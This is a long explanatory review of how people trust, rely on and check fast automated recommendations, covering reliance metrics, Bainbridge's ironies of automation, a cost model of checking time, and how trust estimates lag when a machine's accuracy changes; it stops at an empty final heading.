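# Trust in machine recommendations that arrive faster than people can follow

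## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Automated systems often recommend an action to a person who then has to decide whether to take it. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city is travelling at motorway speed when the car's navigation system recommends the next exit, about five seconds ahead. There may be a traffic jam further on, or the map may predate the roadworks at the bottom of the slip road. The driver can't find out in five seconds and has to turn off or stay on. Engineers and psychologists have studied choices like this for decades, and they distinguish between a handful of terms that people tend to blur in ordinary speech.

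*Trust* is an attitude, the driver's expectation that the device will help in reaching the destination even though the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is an action, here taking the exit. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the device actually is. *Appropriate reliance* is more demanding because it concerns each case. The driver must take the exit when the recommendation is right and stay on the motorway when it is wrong. Accepting wrong recommendations is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right ones is *under-reliance*. *Checking* means testing a recommendation against independent evidence before acting on it, for instance by reading the road signs. A driver under *time pressure* has less time to decide than he or she would take without a deadline. A driver who learns afterwards whether the exit was right gets *outcome feedback*.

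Now suppose the driver reads a sign at the exit saying the road is closed, but turns off anyway because the device recommended it. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including correct evidence against it. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it, as when a driver who passed no sign and had no other evidence accepts a wrong recommendation.

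### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still takes as its starting point, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In its model, borrowed from social psychology, beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they act on their trust, so the number of recommendations they accept is a poor measure of trust.

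On this account, trust matters most where a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, and there it takes the place of supervision. Lee and See wrote that people can base trust on information about how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Our driver probably has only the first of these, a record of past journeys.

They also described several ways trust can fail to match a system. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability overall. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a navigation system is right 95% of the time on motorways and 60% of the time in an old town centre, and the driver trusts it only slightly less in the old town, resolution is poor. Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional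 specificity, the driver trusts the route-finding but doubts the traffic forecasts. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment.

Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, a definition from management research that Lee and See discussed and set aside. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts it, and treats reliance as whether people act on the advice. Both definitions separate trust from reliance, and the data support that distinction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Participants who drew on the underlying evidence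 for their decisions also tended to report relying on the AI less.

A general inclination to trust machines may be an even weaker guide. Lee and See cited a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. If trusting people simply stopped paying attention, the high scorers should have detected fewer failures. Lee and See tentatively suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

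### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, before Lee and See's review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation by switching it off or ignoring it. Lee and See's example of misuse was the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Their example of disuse was some paper-mill operators' rejection of automated controllers that could have helped them.

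According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, a warning system might catch 99% of real hazards and go off falsely on only 1% of safe occasions. If a hazard is present on one occasion in a thousand, then in 100,000 occasions the system catches 99 of the 100 hazards but also produces 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so a person who has learned to ignore the alarm is right about ten times out of eleven, but ignoring a real one may be disastrous.

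Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, abuse, for automation that designers and managers introduce without properly considering how it affects the people who have to work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so whoever set the alarm threshold or the deadline may be part of the reason someone accepts a wrong recommendation.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Misuse and disuse describe patterns of behaviour. To compare people or designs, researchers need rates, and the simplest ones divide the errors by the opportunities for making them:

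$$\text{Over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

$$\text{Under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two people respond to them. Each decision has only two options, as with the motorway exit, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

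| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 88% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Right decisions in the end (of 100) | 84 | 68 |

A person's average trust can match a machine's average accuracy without any appropriate reliance. Person B accepts as many recommendations as the machine gets right, and might correctly estimate that it is right 80 times in 100. But B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so B cannot tell them apart. Person A accepts too many recommendations overall but can tell them apart to some degree, accepting 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

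Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation. If the machine is right in a share *p* of cases and a person who cannot tell right from wrong accepts a share *a* of its recommendations, the expected share of right decisions is

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

For Person B this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to final accuracy. If a machine is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones the person accepts.

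Schoeffer and colleagues define these terms differently from the definitions above. For them, people over-rely when their overall acceptance rate exceeds the machine's accuracy and under-rely when it falls below. By that standard Person A over-relies and Person B does neither, although B does more of both when each case is judged separately.

The formula also shows that B, without any new skill, could make 80 right decisions instead of 68 by accepting every recommendation, though B's over-reliance would then be 100%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) likewise argued in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when nobody can detect a machine's errors, people who want the best performance should always follow a machine that does better than they do on average, and never follow one that does worse. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have some pattern that a person can recognise.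 So a high over-reliance figure does not prove that someone decided badly, especially when there was no time to look for a pattern. This is one reason why some critics consider calibration the wrong goal.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. They instead separate how often a person follows the machine from how well the person can tell one situation from another. In the example, B's problem would be difficulty telling situations apart, which advice to trust the machine more or less would not fix.

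### Measures that start from the person's own answer

The simple rates have a weakness. When Person A accepts a wrong recommendation, the machine may have misled A, or A may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To separate these cases, researchers ask people to decide alone first, then show them the recommendation and let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this procedure, both limited to cases where the first answer and the recommendation differ:

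$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

They left out cases of agreement because no one can tell what a person relied on when all the answers are the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same scheme and accepts the same limit.

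The choice of measure can make a person's reliance look quite different. Suppose that in the 20 cases where the machine was wrong, Person A had independently made the same mistake in 9 and reached the right answer in 11, then gave up 3 of those right answers. In the 80 cases where the machine was right, A agreed from the start in 60, began with a wrong answer in 20, and switched in 16 of those 20. The totals are the same as in the table, but relative self-reliance is 8 out of 11, or 73%, and relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A accepted 12 wrong recommendations, but had already made the same mistake independently in 9 of those cases.

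High scores on these measures can mislead as well, because both must be high to show that someone can tell right advice from wrong. In their 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In the group that saw advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. Participants switched to wrong advice in 28% of the cases where they could have, and to right advice in 30%. People who switched about three times in ten, whether the advice was right or wrong, would have scored nearly the same.

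Explanations in this experiment highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. With them, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a more recent experiment. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. A single combined score would have hidden that explanations did not measurably help participants catch errors.

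For numerical estimates the common measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a driver expects a journey to take 40 minutes, the device predicts 60 and the driver settles on 46, the driver has moved 6 of the 20 minutes towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.3. A weight of zero means that the driver ignored the advice, and one means that the driver adopted it completely. An average of about 0.3 is typical, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people tend to favour their own judgement. But the average can hide differences between drivers, because it is 0.3 both when ten drivers each move 30% of the way and when three adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it. The formula also doesn't account for whether the advice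 was good.

All these measures require people to answer once before they see the machine's recommendation, and that takes time. The driver with five seconds to the exit cannot first write down an opinion. Schoeffer and colleagues pointed out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before the recommendation arrives, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. The measures that best identify the machine's influence therefore change the situation being studied.

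*Beyond AI advice* (2026) partly worked around this for data sets that lacked first answers by comparing people who had received AI advice with a control group who had worked without it. The share of the control group that disagreed with the AI shows how many answers the advice could have changed, and the difference between the two groups shows how many it did change. The method measures the effect on a group but cannot identify which individuals the advice swayed. It also counts any movement away from the AI as zero acceptance, which hides some of the resistance.

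### No agreed yardstick, and few experts

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice from people's behaviour. They found three competing conceptions. Ten studies measured only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final decisions. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which compares people's first and final answers. The remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the machine and keeps it, this is over-reliance under the first conception, is excluded from the calculation under the second, and is "detrimental reliance" under the third.

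The studies varied just as much in the statistics they reported. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance; 10 used relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Statistics with the same name can also measure different quantities. The formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of right answers that people abandoned for wrong advice by the number of all cases of initial disagreement. For Person A, that gives 3 out of 31, or about 10%. Dividing instead by the number of cases where A began with the right answer and the machine was wrong gives 27%, and the simple rate is 60%. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so percentages from different experiments are comparable only if their denominators are comparable.

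Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and only two had participants with relevant domain or AI experience. Seven simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for a first and a final answer, which is a good way to measure influence, but we can learn little from it about someone who has to act at once. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found much the same population in an earlier and wider survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. None of the 96 papers on trust calibration they examined reported a field study, and only eight laboratory studies recruited experts. A student or crowd worker has little at stake and no professional experience of how the machine tends to fail. The experiments can show that a display or a deadline changes behaviour under controlled conditions, but the size of the effect may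 be quite different among pilots or doctors.

Trust is also hard to compare with a machine's accuracy because questionnaires score it on a different scale. A trust rating of five out of seven, for example, has no obvious equivalent in accuracy. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game to avoid this problem. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. They answer a question about trust after every 20 pieces. This gives researchers values for trust, reliance and capability that they can compare directly. The paper describes the plan but has no results. The robot is sometimes too slow but never sorts a piece wrongly, so researchers cannot use the game to study whether people accept wrong recommendations.

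### Too little time and a changing machine

Fast recommendations raise two difficulties that are easy to run together, and Person A can serve to separate them.

Suppose the machine is still right in 80 cases out of 100, but A now has only a few seconds per case, too little time to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If A still accepts 88% of recommendations, but at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, over-reliance rises from 60% to 88% and A's final accuracy falls from 84% to about 73%. If there is no time to respond at all, the outcome depends on the design. In *approval mode* the machine acts only if a person agrees, while in *veto mode* it acts unless a person stops it in time.

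Suppose instead that A has as much time as before and is just as discerning, but the machine's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, perhaps because its map is out of date. A still accepts 95% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, A now accepts 57 right ones and 24 wrong ones, twice as many errors as before. Over-reliance stays at 60% and under-reliance at 5%, because the first is a share of the wrong recommendations and the second a share of the right ones. Final accuracy is again 73%.

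The two cases end at almost the same accuracy but call for different remedies. More time, or a better way of checking, would help in the first. In the second, A needs to learn that the machine has become worse, so that trust changes with the machine's performance over time, which Lee and See described as temporal specificity. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed provide little evidence about this, because they measured reliance in separate interactions and seldom followed how it develops. The two problems also make each other worse, since a driver who has no time to check recommendations can discover that the device has deteriorated only through outcome feedback, after taking the wrong exits.

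## Theory: why checking falls behind fast recommendations

A driver can obey a recommendation to leave the motorway without following the reasoning behind it. To follow the reasoning, the driver has to notice the recommendation, understand the situation, see why the machine recommended leaving, predict what leaving will lead to and compare it with the alternatives. Five seconds may be enough to notice the recommendation and partly understand the situation.

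### What a person has to do

A driver who is watching a lorry merge may notice the prompt a second or two late. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a review of research on people working with automated agents, reports that time pressure narrows attention to the most conspicuous cues. A driver may therefore notice a loud prompt but miss the small road sign that contradicts it. The more signals a machine passes on, the harder it is to pick out the one that matters.

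To understand the situation, the driver has to know which lane the car is in, how the traffic is moving and where the exit leads, all of which changes while the driver is working it out. The navigation system may also be using speed reports from thousands of other cars, including some in a jam that the driver can't see, so the driver and the system don't have the same information.

The reason for the recommendation may be just as hard to see. Any driver would recognise a jam ahead as a reason to change route, but if the machine has combined thousands of reports to find a slightly better route, the reason is too long to take in at speed. If the machine solves the problem in an unfamiliar way, the driver might not recognise any reason for its choice even with an hour to spare. Wiener (1960) raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which described draughts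 programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that designers and operators of such machines lose sight of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

To predict the result, the driver has to imagine the slip road and the detour as they will be when the car gets there. If the action is unfamiliar, the driver can't remember how similar ones turned out. Comparing alternatives multiplies the work because each needs its own prediction, and the machine may have compared hundreds of routes. Neerincx and colleagues write that people under stress consider fewer alternatives and hold more firmly to their first choice. They add that experts often have good rules of thumb for deciding quickly. A commuter who knows the exit can skip most of the steps, but such shortcuts are least useful when the machine recommends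 something that no commuter would have tried.

Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance, because otherwise their criticism may come long after it could have made a difference. A working stop button isn't enough if the operator realizes too late that they should press it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written mainly about process plants, is the classic account of how automation affects the people who monitor it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the automation and take over if it fails, even though it was installed because it does the job better. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time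 that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer is there to make up for inadequate human judgement, the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions either.

She concluded that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the operator can follow, even when this is less technically efficient. She saw no role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

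Bainbridge also explained why operators come to the task badly prepared. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Skills fade without practice. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. In one study she cited, operators who had help from a computer still made the decisions themselves, and the extra work of checking the computer lowered the performance of the whole system.

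The argument is strongest where checking a decision means making it again. Some answers, such as where a puzzle piece goes, are much easier to check than to find, and an operator can check those without following the computer's steps.

### Out of the loop

People who monitor a process instead of controlling it also tend to lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces the loss to poor displays, lapses of attention, complacency and a lack of mental engagement. She describes a conundrum in which more automation, and more reliable automation, make operators less likely to have the critical information and to be able to take over when they need to. Operators may not realise that they have lost awareness. Across 37 studies,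 people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it. Operators who don't know that their understanding is out of date have no reason to check for longer than usual.

Researchers dispute how strong this effect is among professionals. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their earlier analysis of 18 studies. In that analysis, a higher degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title) went with better routine performance and less work for the operator, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved real operators doing complex work.

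Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the simulated plant had failed, while the computerised procedures helping the operators kept working. There is no reason to expect procedures that work properly to make people worse at handling a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. These objections are serious, but they don't show that the effect exists among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex real work.

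### How long is a check worth?

Even an alert operator with full situation awareness has to decide when to stop checking. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same mathematics for people who check AI-written drafts, and traces it to 1940s search theory.

Suppose a machine recommends an action to a control-room operator. The recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, accepting a wrong one costs *L*, and every second of delay costs *k*. If the recommendation is wrong, a check lasting *t* seconds catches the error with probability

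$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here *τ* (tau) measures how hard errors are to find. A check lasting *τ* seconds catches about 63% of them. The operator accepts unless the check turns up an error, so the expected cost is

$$C(t) = kt + pL\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

At the outset, each second of checking lowers the expected loss at a rate of *pL*/*τ* and costs *k*. If *pL* is no greater than *kτ*, even the first moment of checking isn't worth its delay, and the best checking time is zero. Otherwise the operator should go on until the gain from another moment equals its cost, which gives

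$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{pL}{k\tau}$$

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, each accepted error causes a loss of 50 (so *pL* = 5), and *τ* is 10 seconds.

| Cost of delay per second (*k*) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.1 seconds | 80% |
| 0.2 | 9.2 seconds | 60% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 seconds | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

When the penalty for delay triples from 0.2 to 0.6, the best checking time falls from 9.2 seconds to zero. A fixed deadline cuts the check short, so an operator who would like 9.2 seconds but has only five catches 39% of errors instead of 60%.

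Being out of the loop makes this worse, because the operator must first find out what state the plant is in. At *k* = 0.2, the best check lowers the expected loss from 5 to about 3.8. If getting oriented takes more than about six seconds, the delay outweighs that gain, and the operator does better to accept the recommendation immediately.

Lijo shows that, as long as checking is worthwhile at all, a more accurate machine saves the operator time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose the machine now makes half as many errors, one in 20. At *k* = 0.2, the best checking time falls from 9.2 to 2.2 seconds, and the operator catches only 20% of errors. Over-reliance doubles from 40% to 80%, but the operator still accepts four wrong recommendations in every hundred. So a rise in over-reliance may be a sensible response to a better machine.

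Checking takes effort as well as time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) has a formal model in which a person can rationally accept an AI's advice even when they would be more likely to get the answer right alone, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. The choice also depends on how much of the loss from an error the person feels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about programmers who skim AI-written code. The consequences of a missed defect often fall on somebody else, and if they seem remote, a shallow review is a rational choice even for someone who means to be careful.

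### When only trust is left

An operator who doesn't check must still accept or reject the recommendation, based only on how much he or she already trusts the machine. Suppose rejecting a right recommendation causes a loss of 10. A trusting operator believes one recommendation in ten is wrong, while a wary colleague believes one in five is. When delay adds little loss, at *k* = 0.2, both check, the trusting operator for 9.2 seconds and the wary one for 16.1.

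At *k* = 0.6, neither operator checks. The trusting operator accepts every recommendation, because accepting at once has an expected cost of 5 and rejecting at once has an expected cost of 9. This gives 100% over-reliance and zero under-reliance. The wary operator rejects every recommendation, because rejecting has an expected cost of 8, while accepting has an expected cost of 10, or about 9.1 even with the best possible check first. The two reliance figures are therefore reversed for the wary operator.

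Both have the same machine, the same stakes and the same shortage of time. They differ only in what they believed about the machine before the recommendation appeared. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether time pressure generally makes people too credulous or too sceptical, although experiments can measure which happens with a particular group and machine. Neerincx and colleagues likewise warn that too little time to deliberate can lead to uncritical acceptance or rejection.

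### What an explanation has to do

In the model, an explanation helps with a single recommendation only if it lowers *τ*, by making an error easier to catch. For the operator at *k* = 0.6, checking isn't worthwhile without an explanation. If an explanation halves *τ* to 5 seconds, a 2.6-second check becomes worthwhile and catches 40% of errors, but the gain is small, and spending more than about 0.8 seconds reading the explanation cancels it. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves *τ* unchanged does harm, because it lowers the operator's estimate of *p* and therefore the time spent checking.

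*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar view from the experimental literature. Its example is an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, although a faulty path doesn't prove that no good one exists. Most explanations in the reviewed studies instead highlighted the words or factors that had influenced the AI, which shows something about how it reached its answer but little about whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld classified 29 experimental tasks, and people and AI together clearly did better than either alone only in the five with checkable explanations. They made the classification themselves after the results were known, so it supports the theory but doesn't independently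 test it.

The maze also shows the limit of Bainbridge's argument, because a person can check the path by tracing it without following the machine's search. But many fast recommendations can't be checked this way. A recommendation to leave the motorway because of a jam further on is a forecast, and the driver can't inspect the jam before passing the exit.

Where this kind of check is possible, it prevents the operator from accepting more wrong recommendations than better machine accuracy can. At *k* = 0.2, halving the machine's error rate left the operator accepting four wrong recommendations in a hundred, but halving *τ* would reduce that number to two.

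### Where the assumptions fail

The operator in the model never overturns a right answer, but real people do. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate and could revise their first answer when the AI disagreed. One group followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other and did worse, apparently because they kept answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. That figure is so low partly because an answer that differs from a reliable machine's is more likely to be wrong. Rejecting right recommendations can easily make checking harmful. With the numbers used above, a 9.2-second check saves about 1.2 on average. If it also leads the operator to reject more than about 13% of right recommendations, losing 10 each time, accepting everything without a check would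 have been better.

The exponential curve also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. A driver who checks the navigation system against a phone that uses the same outdated map won't find the map's errors, however long the check takes. Suppose 30% of the machine's errors are invisible to the operator for this kind of reason. At *k* = 0.2, the best checking time drops from 9.2 to 5.6 seconds, and the check catches 30% of all errors instead of 60%. If 60% are invisible, checking is no longer worth the time. The recommendation itself can also make errors harder for people to notice. Endsley notes that people tend to anchor on what an AI recommends and then let it guide their search for information, so its biases compound their own.

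Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails for other detection curves, where errors become easier or harder to find as a check goes on. But for any curve, people who trust a machine more than it deserves check for at most as long as they should, and they let through at least as many errors as they would with a correct estimate of its reliability.

The model also assumes that the operator knows the machine's error rate. Lijo calculates that, where some checking still takes place, believing a machine to be ten times more reliable than it is causes nearly five times as much loss as believing it to be ten times less reliable. He also tested the idea in October 2026 with an AI model as the checker. Its task was to check nine figures in each of a series of AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures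 per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, against none when the stated rate was correct. The formula prescribes shortening checks gradually, but the AI model switched between checking and not checking. Neither the calculation nor the test shows how people would behave.

A good estimate requires many checks. With *k* = 0.2 in the example, the operator should stop checking once fewer than 4% of recommendations are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, they would need 74 thorough checks in a row without finding an error, on a machine that stayed the same throughout. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes this dependence on checking in a simulation where people can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and using it unchecked gives them a noisier and overly favourable impression.

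## Theory: how quickly trust can follow a machine that changes

A software update, a worn sensor or a change in the weather can make a machine less accurate without anyone telling the operator. The operator then has to revise a belief based on experience from when the machine was more accurate.

Trust rests partly on the operator's belief about how often the machine is right. That belief behaves like a running estimate that rises or falls each time the operator learns whether a recommendation was right. How quickly it can follow changes in the machine's accuracy depends mainly on how much weight the operator gives to old experience.

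### An estimate that lags

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and an operator has learned the outcomes of 200 recommendations, 190 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy then falls to 80%. Of the next 50 outcomes, 40 are right and 10 wrong.

One method is to average everything. If the operator began with a uniform prior, meaning that every accuracy from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

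$$\frac{\text{right} + 1}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + 2}$$

This is 191/202, or 94.6%, before the drop and 231/252, or 91.7%, after the 50 new outcomes. The machine made as many errors in the last 50 recommendations as in the 200 before them, but the average fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

Another method is to discount old outcomes by 5% each time a new one arrives:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + 0.05\,(x - r_{\text{old}})$$

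Here *r* is the estimate, and *x* is 1 if the latest recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Psychologists call this a delta rule. If the estimate starts at 95%, its expected value *n* outcomes after the drop is 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Known outcomes since the drop | Estimate from averaging everything | Expected estimate with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 89.0% |
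| 50 | 91.7% | 81.2% |
| 200 | 87.3% | 80.0% |

Long experience makes the averaging method even slower. A colleague who had seen 1,900 right and 100 wrong outcomes before the drop would still estimate the accuracy at 94.6% after the same 50 outcomes.

Discounting older outcomes makes the estimate noisier when the machine isn't changing. With the machine steady at 95%, the discounted estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the average of 200 outcomes. A single error lowers the estimate from 95% to about 90%, and a second error immediately afterward lowers it to 86%, so ordinary bad luck can look like a decline. With heavier discounting, the estimate would follow a real drop faster but fluctuate more. The best rate depends on how often the machine changes, which the operator usually doesn't know.

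The lag matters because the operator's estimate of accuracy determines how long they check. In the earlier model of checking, with a delay penalty of 0.2 per second, an operator who knew that accuracy had fallen to 80% would check for 16.1 seconds and accept four wrong recommendations in every hundred. One who still believed it was 91.7% would check for 7.3 seconds and accept between nine and ten.

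### How much evidence a drop takes

Instead of keeping a running estimate, the operator could ask whether the drop has happened. An error is four times as likely from a machine that is right 80% of the time as from one that is right 95% of the time. Each error therefore multiplies the odds of a drop by 4, while each right recommendation multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the machine really has dropped to 80%, the average evidence from one outcome is

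$$0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} \approx 0.14$$

Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to ln 100, or about 4.6, and reaching it takes about 33 known outcomes on average. Luck makes a large difference, since four errors in a row would be enough. If the operator learns only one outcome in ten, reaching the same evidence takes about 330 recommendations. In that time the machine makes about 66 errors, some 50 more than at its old accuracy.

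| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Known outcomes needed | Recommendations needed if one outcome in ten is known |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 223 | 2,230 |
| 80% | 33 | 330 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 55 |

A machine that makes a recommendation every second makes 330 in five and a half minutes. But their outcomes may take days to come in, so the operator could accept thousands more before the evidence is complete.

Real operators would usually need longer than this. The calculation assumes that the operator knows both accuracies and starts counting at the moment of the drop. It also assumes that the outcomes the operator hears about are a fair sample, which they aren't if errors are noticed only when they cause trouble. The odds also depend on what the operator believed beforehand. If the operator put the chance of a drop at one in a thousand, evidence of 100 to 1 still leaves the odds at about ten to one against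 it.

### Which rule people follow

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) fitted eight models to the judgements of 240 students from three earlier experiments. The students classified ships with the help of an automated aid, whose accuracy changed without warning in most conditions. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next classification would be correct. For 83% of the students, there was a clear best-fitting model. The model that averages all experience was the best fit for at most 9% of them in any condition.

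A two-speed learning model gave the best overall fit in seven of the eight conditions. It keeps a slow and a fast running estimate, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. On average, the slow estimate moved 1% to 4% of the way toward each new outcome, and the fast one 11% to 44%. At 3%, an estimate takes about 23 outcomes to cover half the distance to a new accuracy, and at 35% it takes fewer than two. The students' judgements therefore lagged behind lasting changes but also jumped in response to the latest outcome.

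Individuals differed widely. Depending on the condition, 9% to 37% of the clear cases fitted a model that resembles the test for a drop. In this "if it ain't broke" model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then base a new one on the outcomes since the apparent change. Another 7% to 47% showed no learning, though some of these students may not have been trying.

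More recent data also contain many estimates that don't change. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who reported after each one how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the report didn't change. Overall, the reports changed about half as much as Bayesian updating would require (a slope of 0.494), but those that did change moved nearly as much as required (a slope of 0.949). The more an outcome differed from what someone expected, the more likely their report was to change.

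The second slope leaves out every case in which people did not change their report, even though their belief may have changed slightly. Biswas and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people ignore two outcomes in three and learn almost perfectly from the rest. For example, if someone is 90% confident in the AI and gives that belief as much weight as ten outcomes, one more success should raise their estimate by only 0.9 percentage points. Few people would bother to enter such a small change on a scale from 0 to 100.

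### Do failures count for more?

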